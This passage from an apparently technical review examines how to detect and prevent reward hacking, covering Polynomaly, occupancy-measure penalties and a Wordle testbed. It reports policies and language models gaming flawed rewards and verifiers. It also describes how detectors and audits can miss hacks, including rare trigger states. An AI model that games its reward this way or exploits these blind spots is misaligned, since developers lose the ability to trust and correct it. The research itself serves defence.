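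The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled, drawn from games and other simulators. This result is not good evidence for the stress test, because none of the six detectors that the appendix describes for these episodes changes format or content, and two of them use the true reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for the same six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*.

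Akter and colleagues also describe their method as an early warning. In the summarisation runs with GPT-4 as judge, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The alarm came at checkpoint 4, or checkpoint 3 with a different judge. Across all conditions, the median alarm came three checkpoints before the model began losing more than half of its human comparisons. But the falling correlation is the split between proxy and true reward, so the split was already under way when the alarm came, although people had not yet noticed worse outputs. The published protocol also reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration, with no alarms, so a developer who followed it would not have received the warnings at checkpoints 3 and 4 in time.

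### Divergence and reasoning length

The KL divergence from the starting model and the length of the model's reasoning are also easy to record. Wang and colleagues compared a run in which the problem ID gave away the answer with a run that had no loophole. The divergence rose in parallel in both runs, and reasoning length also moved similarly, so neither could serve as a warning. Their own score, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward, separated the two runs, but only after hacking had begun.

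Learning to solve problems honestly also changes a model, so the result for divergence is not surprising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a bound on how much divergence can reveal:

|p_H − p_H,start| ≤ √(KL/2)

At a divergence of 0.02 from the starting model, the probability of a hack can have changed by at most 10 percentage points, which is reassuring if the starting model rarely hacked. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change. Even a divergence that large may come from the model moving towards correct responses.

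Reasoning length can reveal some extreme hacks. In one of Wang and colleagues' programming experiments, the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". The smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, which would be visible in a plot of reasoning length. The maths runs show that a model can also hack without such a change.

### Using smaller models to predict a split

A developer can try to predict a split by training a capability ladder, a series of smaller models, on the same reward. The ladder might have models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each audited separately. If any model's true success falls while its proxy reward rises, the developer knows the reward is flawed and can repair it before the largest run.

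Finding no split across a series of increasingly capable models is much weaker evidence than finding one. If an audit of 100 outputs finds no hacks, the real rate could still be as high as 3%, and in Khalifa and colleagues' models, hacking spread quickly from a low rate. If the true reward falls only at a phase transition, the fall won't show up in models below that point.

Smooth declines are easier to predict. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula still held well beyond the data they had used to choose it. But they had a gold score to fit it to, and they predicted the effect of stronger optimisation, not of a more capable model. No researchers in these experiments predicted an abrupt split using only models that had not yet shown one.

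A ladder of model sizes can also mislead, because hacking doesn't always increase with size. Khalifa and colleagues found a smaller model that hacked where a larger one did not. The larger model began hacking only after fine-tuning on data that contained a few hacks, so a useful ladder has to copy the training data as well as the reward. The small models also need to be trained long enough for a hack to appear, since disguising the answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment only delayed the hack.

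A detector that works on the small models may do worse on the large one. Wang and colleagues had language models read the reasoning of eight models that had learned to hack their reward, and the stronger hacking models were harder to catch. Comparing outputs with known answers at every model size would avoid relying on how suspicious the reasoning looks.

The growth condition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a shorter-range forecast within a single run. In the simulated choice problem, its predicted growth rate agreed with the measured change in the balance between hacks and correct responses. However, it describes only the current direction of change, and calculating it requires knowing which accepted responses are hacks. It could help a developer judge whether a known hack is about to spread, but not whether the model will discover a new one.

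## How does comparison with a trusted policy work, and how well did it do?

An audit works only if someone can tell whether an output is correct. When nobody can, engineers may still have a trusted policy to compare with the new one. Pan and colleagues tested how well this comparison detects reward hacking. Their 2022 benchmark, Polynomaly, uses small traffic and COVID networks like those in their capability experiments.

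### How the benchmark works

Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on five misspecified rewards. They estimated each policy's true reward by averaging over simulator runs, 5 for traffic and 32 for COVID. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies. After they excluded the ambiguous policies, 74 remained, 10 to 23 per task, and 38 of the 74 were problematic.

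Leaving out the ambiguous policies makes the test easier than real use, where a detector would also have to classify borderline cases. The labels are also relative, since a policy counts as problematic for doing worse than others in the collection rather than for falling below a fixed standard.

For each task, the detector receives the trusted policy and a set of policies without labels. It then does the following for each unknown policy:

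1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, for 270 steps in traffic or 200 in COVID. Such a run is called a rollout.
2. At each step, record the unknown policy's action distribution, which is the probability it gives to each action, and the distribution that the trusted policy would give in the same state.
3. Calculate the distance between the two distributions.
4. Combine the distances from all the steps into a single suspicion score.

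The unknown policy stays in control throughout, which is safe in a simulator but may not be on a real road. The detector uses neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

### Two distances between action distributions

Let P be the unknown policy's action distribution in some state, Q the trusted policy's, and M the average of the two. Pan and colleagues used two distances. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far P and Q each are from M, using the KL divergence:

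JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The other is the Hellinger distance, which they define for a list of actions as:

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

Most textbooks call this quantity the squared Hellinger distance and its square root the Hellinger distance. Taking the square root of each step's value would not change which of two steps looks more unusual, but it could change how rollouts rank after averaging.

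Suppose a car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. The unknown policy gives these actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the trusted policy gives them (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Their average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The KL divergence from P to M is then:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 + 0 − 0.139 = 0.253

The divergence from Q to M is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is about 0.253 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the Hellinger distance, accelerating and braking each contribute (√0.7 − √0.1)², or 0.271, and holding speed contributes nothing, so half the sum is also 0.271.

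The two distances are almost equal when P and Q are similar. They differ more when P and Q have little in common, since the JSD can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693, while this version of the Hellinger distance can reach 1.

Both distances are symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the example would give the same numbers. A detector that uses them can show that one policy brakes where the other accelerates, but not which one is driving badly.

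### Averaging over steps, or taking the range

The detector combines the distances from a rollout by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). This choice matters when a policy misbehaves only briefly.

Suppose the unknown policy matches the trusted one exactly at 19 steps of a 20-step rollout. At the other step it differs as in the example above, with a Hellinger distance of 0.271. The mean distance is then 0.271/20, or about 0.014, while the range is still 0.271. In a 270-step traffic rollout with one such step, the mean would be only 0.001.

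In a second example, the policy being tested has a harmless habit. At every step, the trusted policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, while the tested policy chooses one 70% of the time and the other 30%. The distance is about 0.021 at each step, so the mean is also about 0.021 and the range is zero. This harmless policy looks more suspicious than the one with a serious deviation when they are compared by mean, but correctly looks less suspicious when they are compared by range.

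The range has the opposite weakness. A policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.271 at every step has a range of zero, the same as a perfect copy. The range also depends on only two steps, so one unusual step in an otherwise ordinary rollout can trigger an alarm.

Averaging causes the same problem in language models, where developers commonly track the KL divergence from a reference model. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, while barely changing the overall divergence. They conclude that tracking a model's outputs this way is not enough to detect such exploitation during training.

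### What the detectors scored

Pan and colleagues reported three detectors: the mean JSD, the mean Hellinger distance and the range of the Hellinger distance. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the best F1 score over all thresholds. The last column, which is not in their results, gives the F1 score for flagging every policy.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | F1 if all flagged |
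|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 76.2%, 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Highway merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 57.1%, 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Highway merge, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7%, 0.583 | 55.4%, 0.646 | 71.4%, 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 74.1%, 0.857 | 0.857 |
| COVID, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2%, 0.706 | 59.5%, 0.750 | 88.1%, 0.923 | 0.632 |

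The AUROC ranges from 45.2%, slightly worse than chance, to 88.9%, and every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors that use the mean rank policies little better than chance on the ontological merge task, where a network stops a car on the ramp to raise average speed, although this behaviour is obvious to a person watching the simulator.

The range did better than the mean on both ontological tasks and worse on the other three. In the COVID case, the more capable network imposed restrictions early in an outbreak. If it otherwise behaved much like the trusted network, the difference would be concentrated in a few days, which would favour the range. Pan and colleagues do not test this explanation, and five tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

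An engineer could not count on getting the best result in each row, because finding out which detector works best on a task requires labelled policies. An engineer who could label policies reliably would have less need for a detector. Pan and colleagues present all three detectors as baselines and take the variation between tasks as a sign that better detectors are possible.

### How much the results can support

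The AUROC figures are based on few comparisons. The COVID task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs, so each pair moves the AUROC by 2.4 points. The range detector ranked 37 pairs correctly, the mean Hellinger detector 25 and the mean JSD detector 19. The last two differ only in their distance formula, and the two formulas usually give similar values, so the six-pair gap suggests that many of these policies had very similar scores.

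A detector that ranked the COVID policies at random would get at least 37 of the 42 pairs right about 1.1% of the time. Random ranking would match or beat the best bottleneck result, 24 of 27 pairs, 3.2% of the time, and the best results on the three merge tasks between about 6% and 9% of the time. The table has 15 results, and if 15 detectors independently ranked the COVID policies at random, the chance that at least one would do as well as the range detector is about 15%. The evidence that distance from the trusted policy carries some information is therefore fairly good for the COVID and bottleneck tasks and weak for the others.

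The F1 scores are less informative than the AUROC figures, although they look better. Five of the 15 F1 scores, including all three on the merge task with misweighting, match what a detector would get by flagging every policy. Even the 0.900 on the bottleneck task comes from flagging all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. On the scope task, a score of 0.818 means flagging all nine problematic policies and four of the seven acceptable ones.

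These scores also use the best threshold chosen in hindsight, but an engineer has to set one before knowing which policies are bad. A threshold from one task might not suit another, because the usual distance between two acceptable policies depends on the simulator and the trusted network.

Some of the printed F1 scores are also inconsistent with the rest of the table. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × problematic policies caught / (policies flagged + problematic policies)

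In the ontological merge task, seven of the 23 policies are problematic, and no combination of alarms gives an F1 of 0.646 or 0.842. In the merge task with misweighting, a detector that ranks 17 of its 21 pairs correctly, with no tied policies, must reach an F1 of at least 0.857 at some threshold, but the table has 0.824. The AUROC values are safer to use because each corresponds to a whole number of pairs.

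The COVID result for the range detector passes this check. An F1 of 0.923 means that the detector caught all six problematic policies and wrongly flagged one acceptable policy. Together with the 37 correct pairs, this means that even the most successful detector on this task ranked an acceptable policy as the second most suspicious, above five of the six problematic ones.

### Choosing the trusted policy

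Pan and colleagues chose small and medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking in their earlier experiments. This means they used the true reward to choose the trusted policies, even though the detector was not given it. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward has to rely on people who watch the policy and judge its behaviour acceptable.

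A trusted policy can be safe but too weak to be a useful reference. In the ontological merge task, the trusted policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units, whereas the merge task with misweighting used two layers of 96. A network that small probably drives crudely, so a better driver would differ from it at many steps. If the acceptable policies differ from the trusted one as much as the problematic ones do, no threshold will separate them. This could explain why the mean detectors came close to chance on the ontological merge task, although Pan and colleagues did not repeat the test with a stronger trusted network.

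A stronger trusted policy would reduce these false alarms, but a larger network is more likely to be hacking the reward already. If the trusted network stopped cars on the ramp, the detector would treat stopping as normal and flag a network whose cars merged. People checking the trusted policy can also miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, and the detector will then miss it in every new policy that shares it.

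Choosing a trusted policy also means judging what counts as good behaviour. If the trusted COVID network reacts late to an outbreak, as the smaller networks did, a policy that restricts people earlier will look suspicious, even if the health department using the detector would prefer the earlier restrictions.

The comparison can also fail when the unknown policy reaches situations that the trusted policy has never encountered. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, note that a policy learned from human data may act strangely in states outside that data. A single unusual action can lead to a state where the trusted policy is no longer a meaningful reference. For example, a trusted network that always merges may never have controlled a car that has been standing on the ramp for several minutes. Its action there might match the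 unknown policy's or differ from it, but either result would be weak evidence about whether the unknown policy is reward hacking.

Engineers could reduce some of these problems by training several trusted policies from different random starts and having people check each one. The distances between them would show how much acceptable policies normally differ, which would help engineers set a threshold. Polynomaly provides only one trusted policy per task, so its results do not show how much using several would help.

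### Later work

There appear to be no published results for a later detector on Polynomaly's own policies. Laidlaw and colleagues came closest by training new policies in Pan and colleagues' simulators. They found that comparing the states two policies visit predicted hacking much more accurately than comparing their actions. Some of Akter and colleagues' simulator detectors need the true reward, which is unavailable to detectors in Polynomaly.

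*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, directly tested whether distance from a trusted policy can separate hacking from harmless change. The policies played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The policies came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and could choose from only 156 words, so the author could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

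The true reward was highest for solving the word quickly, while the flawed proxy rewards gave points for coloured tiles. Seven attempts to train a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hackers to imitate a script that collected tiles. The strongest hacker solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 58.0% for the trusted policy and 53.0% for the model it started from. But it took longer to solve them, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A developer who tracked only the share of games solved would have preferred it to the trusted policy.

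The detection method needed only records of games that the trusted policy had played, so nobody had to run the new policy. It gives each recorded game a weight w, which is the probability of that sequence of guesses under the new policy divided by its probability under the trusted one. If the policies are similar, every weight is close to 1. If the new policy prefers guesses that the trusted one rarely makes, almost every recorded game gets a weight near zero, and a few get very large ones. The effective sample size measures how many games still count:

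ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Four games with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. With weights of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ESS is 1.06, because one game has almost all the weight. Dividing the ESS by the number of games gives a share between 0 and 1, and a share near zero is the warning sign.

The alarm went off for every hacker tested, with a share of 0.00. It also went off for the best harmless policy, which had become better at the game and had a share of 0.03. The author then tried six diagnostics on harmless policies whose weights varied as much as the hackers' did, and none was specific to hacking. For a harmless policy that stayed close to the trusted one, however, the records gave an accurate estimate of its score, 0.397 against measured values of about 0.385 to 0.401.

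The author got better results by counting how often a policy chose words to which the trusted policy gave only its minimum probability. The share was at most 5% for the harmless policies and 15 to 16% for the hackers. It was also 12% for a policy that had simply become worse at the game, so at best the measure separates harmful changes from harmless ones. The author treats this as a possible pattern, not a working detector. The study used one training seed and included no hacker that kept to words the trusted policy often chose. The hackers had also learned from a script with very unusual preferences, which may have made them easier to notice than hackers that arise in training.

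### Trusting data instead of a policy

A better policy also differs from the reference, so some researchers have looked for a comparison that doesn't penalise improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) starts from trusted experience instead of a trusted policy. The agent first learns to estimate how much reward a policy will earn, using recorded steps that contain no hacking.

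When the agent later receives a reward that its estimate did not predict, it makes two copies of itself. One trains with the new step in its data and the other without it. The agent runs both and scores them with its existing estimate, which stays fixed during the comparison. If the copy that learned from the new step scores lower, the agent discards the step. The reference is a version of the same agent at the same stage of training, so it improves as the agent does.

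In one small grid world, the agent has to push a box up, but a faulty cell gives five extra points. An ordinary agent collects the points repeatedly and pushes the box down. The modified agent rejected the steps that led to this behaviour. In a second version, collecting the points does not interfere with pushing the box up, and the modified agent accepted every step. A detector that measured only distance from the earlier policy could have raised an alarm in both versions.

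Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. The agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after the trusted data did much worse, which shows that staying too close to a weak reference hurts performance.

The method still needs someone to supply clean data. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected it in versions with the loophole removed, which requires knowing what the loophole is. For the robots, data from random actions was enough, because random actions were unlikely to trigger the faults, one of which required the arm to stay in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. A loophole that random actions often trigger would contaminate such data.

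The researchers also prove that if the agent's estimate is always within ε of the true return, accepting a step makes the policy at most 2ε worse than the copy that ignored it. But measuring ε requires the true reward, so an engineer who lacks it can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

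## Which kind of distance from the reference matters?

Distance measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, but not whether it is better or worse. A detector that finds a large distance may have found a policy that drives better than the trusted one or a policy that stops cars on the ramp.

The same problem affects training. To discourage hacking, developers often subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, equal to a weight λ times the distance from the trusted policy. Suppose an improved policy gains 1 point of proxy reward at a distance of 2, while a hack gains 5 points at a distance of 3. The improved policy scores higher than the trusted one only if λ is below 0.5, and higher than the hack only if λ is above 4, so it can't outscore both at any weight. If the hack were at a distance of 20, any λ between 0.22 and 0.5 would work. Opryshko and colleagues note that defences that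 keep a policy close to a safe reference generally face this conflict between suppressing hacking and allowing real improvement.

A distance measure is most useful if it places reward hacks much further from the trusted policy than it places improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing the states two policies reach does this better than comparing their actions.

### Comparing where policies lead

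In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed Pan and colleagues' goals, making the patient's health the true reward and the cost of treatment the proxy. A policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step, so its action distributions stay close to the trusted policy's. But the small reductions add up and leave the patient in very different states, with blood sugar levels that are rare under the trusted policy.

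The occupancy measure captures this difference. For a policy π, it gives each pair of a state s and an action a the weight:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ_t γ^t 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)]

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is roughly the share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a. A state-only version ignores the action.

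The two kinds of distance can rank policies differently. In one grid world, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered and earns a high proxy reward. The policy that goes to the sprinkler was closer to the trusted policy than the best policy was, as measured by the KL divergence between action distributions. But the best policy was closer in occupancy measure, because it and the trusted policy both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

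Occupancy distance also limits how much the true reward can change, even if nobody knows what it is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward per step of a policy π and the trusted policy can differ by at most Σ|μ_π − μ_0|, where μ_π and μ_0 are their occupancy measures. If this sum is 0.1, the true reward can have risen or fallen by at most 0.1 per step, so this bound doesn't show the direction of the change either.

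### A guarantee for correlated proxies

The revised version of the paper, *Correlated Proxies*, uses the proxy reward to give the bound a direction. It defines a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Average speed could meet this condition on the highway if the trusted policy rarely stops a car on the ramp, because faster traffic would then usually mean shorter commutes.

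Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This definition depends heavily on the choice of trusted policy. If the trusted policy is poor, a new policy could exploit the proxy in some situations without counting as reward hacking, because it still earns more true reward overall.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove the following bound:

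G_true ≥ (1/r) × [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

G_proxy is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the trusted policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. G_true is the equivalent for the true reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the distance between the occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_0)² / μ_0

Dividing by μ_0 makes the divergence very sensitive to states that the trusted policy rarely visits. Suppose the trusted policy leaves a patient's blood sugar too high 5% of the time and the new policy does so 50% of the time. If we count only two states, too high and not too high, χ² is about 4.3. If the trusted policy left blood sugar too high only 1% of the time, χ² would be about 24.3. If it never did, χ² would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

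The bound comes from splitting the proxy reward into two parts, with both rewards measured in standard deviations from their averages under the trusted policy. One part is r times the true reward. The other is error, which has a variance of 1 − r² under the trusted policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². In the worst case, error accounts for that much of the proxy gain, and only the rest reflects a gain in true reward.

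Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy has gained 2 standard deviations of proxy reward. At a χ² of 4, the guaranteed gain in true reward is:

(2 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 1.0

The true reward must have risen by at least one standard deviation. At a χ² of about 11.1 the guaranteed gain is zero, and at 25 the bound allows a fall of up to 1.25 standard deviations.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the proxy gain to √χ², so a gain of 2 requires a χ² of at least 4. The guaranteed gain of 1.0 in the example is therefore the largest possible for this correlation and proxy gain. The bound is only useful if the proxy is fairly good. With a proxy gain of 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees some improvement when χ² is between 4 and 11.1, but the upper limit falls to 5.3 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 4.4 with a correlation of 0.3.

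### A negative bound does not prove harm

When the bound is −1.25, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 1.25 standard deviations, but it may also have risen. With a correlation of 0.5, the following construction from Laidlaw and colleagues shows how far the bound can be from the real change.

In two-thirds of cases, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. The good action has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, while the bad action has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. In the remaining third, the agent has no real choice and receives a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. The trusted policy picks the good action half the time, and a new policy always picks it. The new policy gains 0.41 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² of 0.67, which gives a lower bound of −0.60 on its gain in true reward. Its true reward actually rises by 0.82 standard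 deviations.

No other policy in this example gets a bound above zero either, so the method could never certify an improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a similar case and another where the policy with the highest bound is the best possible one. An engineer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the bound will be useful in a given environment.

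Raising an alarm at every negative bound would flag many harmless policies. The bound works better as a certificate of improvement, because a positive value means the new policy is better than the trusted one, provided the estimates of r and χ² are right.

### Why action distances give no general guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The proof covers a broad family of distances, including the KL and chi-squared divergences, and any increasing function of a distance in that family.

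It uses an agent that can leave one state for another but can never go back. The true reward favours staying, while the proxy favours leaving. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the proxy correlated with the true reward overall. Suppose the trusted policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step, and the new policy with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only about 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in the first state rather than the second falls from about a half to about a third.

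With leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the KL divergence drops to about 0.0004, but the share of time spent in the better state still falls from a half to a third. So for any penalty a designer chooses, there is some environment that lasts long enough for the proxy gain from the harmful change to exceed the penalty.

In a single environment with a known discount factor, the action distance limits how far the true reward can fall, but this limit is looser than the occupancy limit by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. To compensate, a developer would have to keep the new policy's actions so close to the trusted policy's that the new policy could hardly improve.

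For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of distance are the same. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so both policies receive the same prompts, and any difference in occupancy comes from their responses. The KL divergences also match if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial response. This helps explain why penalties on action distance have worked reasonably well for chatbots.

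Agents that act over many steps generally don't meet these conditions. Their environment may respond unpredictably, and different sequences of actions may lead to the same state. For a coding agent, the result also depends on what counts as a state. Two agents could make the same edits in a different order and end up with identical files. They would look different if we compared their full transcripts, but the same if we compared only the finished repositories.

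### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action and occupancy penalties in traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, in a tomato grid world and on a chatbot. They trained the trusted policy to imitate a model of human driving in the traffic simulator, a mix of hand-written and real government strategies in the COVID simulator, and a standard insulin controller in the glucose simulator. For the tomato grid world, they took a policy trained on the true reward and made 10% of its actions random.

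The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in the four environments with many steps. Higher is better. Each penalty column gives the best result over all the weights tried, for both KL and chi-squared divergence.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
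| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.5 | −43.4 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy hacked the reward in all four environments. In the glucose simulator, the best action penalty gave a policy no better than the trusted one, while the best occupancy penalty gave one close to a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic environment, the two penalties did about equally well. The comparison slightly favours occupancy penalties because their column reports the best result across both state-only and state-action versions, which is twice as many settings.

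On the chatbot, where the two distances coincide, Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared with KL penalties. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a much larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, while the weakest penalties of either kind scored about 9. The difference was clearer when GPT-4o mini compared the responses with those of the original model. The chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs, while the KL models won between 12% and 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

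The results in the table depend on choosing the weight λ with the true reward, which an engineer usually couldn't do. The 2024 version of the paper tests a rule for KL penalties that doesn't need the true reward. It picks the weight at which the distance from the trusted policy falls most sharply compared with the next smaller weight. With a state-action occupancy penalty, the rule gave policies better than the trusted one in traffic, COVID and the tomato world. In the glucose simulator, however, the resulting policy had a true reward of −181.7 thousand, far below the trusted policy's −72.6 thousand, so it was still reward hacking by the paper's definition. With an action penalty, the rule did even worse there, at −459.9 thousand.

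When no trusted policy is available, a developer can instead reward distance from a policy known to hack, though this does not rule out other bad behaviour. Rewarding occupancy distance raised the true reward above the hacking policy's in all four environments, but the resulting policies still did worse than the trusted policy in glucose, COVID and the tomato world. Action distance did better than occupancy distance in glucose and COVID, but it failed in traffic and the tomato world.

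### From prevention to detection

These experiments test whether a penalty prevents hacking during training. The bound could also help engineers check finished policies. An engineer would estimate the proxy gain and χ² and accept the policy if the bound was positive. This use is an inference that Laidlaw and colleagues did not test.

They did test whether the occupancy distance itself predicts hacking. They divided their training runs into ten segments each and marked a segment as hacking if the policy earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the trusted policy. Using KL divergences, they obtained these AUROC values:

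| Environment | Occupancy distance | Action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Glucose | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy distance did better in every environment, but the test was probably easier than real use. The runs ranged from no penalty to very strong penalties, so many segments came from policies that were either hacking badly or almost copying the trusted policy. Segments of the same run also resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of segments.

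The traffic result also shows how much a score depends on the policies tested. Action distance reached 0.98 here, but the detectors that averaged it did little better than chance on Pan and colleagues' policies for the same flaw, a reward that uses average speed in place of commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues used a different trusted policy and classified different policies, so the choice of distance may not be the main reason for the gap.

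### Estimating the bound

To calculate the bound, an engineer needs the correlation r, which depends on the unmeasured true reward. But r concerns only the trusted policy's behaviour, which people may be able to judge even when they can't judge the new policy's. They could estimate r by scoring a sample of the trusted policy's steps and comparing their scores with the proxy's. For a reward model learned from data, Laidlaw and colleagues show that if its mean squared error on the trusted policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the error is 20% of that variance, r is at least 0.8.

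Overestimating r can produce a false certificate. With a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 9, the bound is +0.25 if r is 0.8 but −0.67 if r is 0.6. If the people who score behaviour share a blind spot with the proxy, the measured correlation will be too high.

The divergence χ² is also hard to measure, because a realistic environment has far too many states to count visits to each one. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the new policy's visits from the trusted policy's. After ideal training, its output d for a state and action is the logarithm of how many times more often the new policy visits them:

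d(s, a) = log(μ_π(s, a) / μ_0(s, a))

Averaging e^d − 1 over the new policy's visits then gives χ². The exponential magnifies errors in d. If the correct d is 4.6, the new policy makes that visit about 100 times as often as the reference policy, but an output of 5.6 from the discriminator would raise the estimate to about 270 times.

Laidlaw and colleagues trim the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate χ², to keep training stable. This is reasonable for a training penalty but risky for a certificate. Suppose 0.5% of the new policy's visits are to states it reaches 2,000 times as often as the trusted policy does. These visits add about 10 to χ², and trimming would remove them. With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, estimating χ² as 5 instead of 15 would raise the bound from −0.40 to +0.82. In the glucose simulator, the discriminator's output closely matched the correct ratios for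 a policy trained with the penalty, but that is a limited check.

Later researchers have also used the true reward to set up this kind of comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses methods that rely on a reference policy as baselines. To make these baselines as strong as possible, the researchers chose the type of distance and the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. An engineer without the true reward would have to choose both some other way, and might choose badly.

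*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm is also limited because it trains against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation. The paper instead trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward in that set. In its experiments, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier algorithm. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an engineer could also inspect the worst-case reward's weights to see what would make the policy score poorly.

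### When the difference is hidden in a rare state

All these distances depend on finding situations where the new policy behaves differently. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how slow that search can be. In its example, an agent starts at a junction that sends it down one of many branches at random. Each branch has a corresponding policy that takes an unusual action there and behaves normally everywhere else, and all these policies earn the same reward.

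Suppose there are 1,000 branches. The auditor knows all 1,000 possible policies and can ask for the exact action distribution in any state, but has to work out which policy is in use. With 100 queries, the auditor has a 10% chance of checking the right branch. Otherwise, 900 policies remain and the auditor has to guess. The chance of success is at most:

100/1,000 + (900/1,000) × (1/900) = 10.1%

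Identifying the policy with 90% probability would take 899 queries. More generally, if at most b of M policies behave unusually in any one state, the probability of identifying the policy with n queries is at most (nb + 1)/M.

Real auditors often see only sampled actions, which makes the search much slower. Suppose a policy normally takes an action half the time but takes it 54% of the time in one of 64 possible trigger states. An auditor would need on the order of 40,000 samples to detect the trigger reliably, according to Shihab and colleagues. A practical method that scans every state might need about 830,000 samples.

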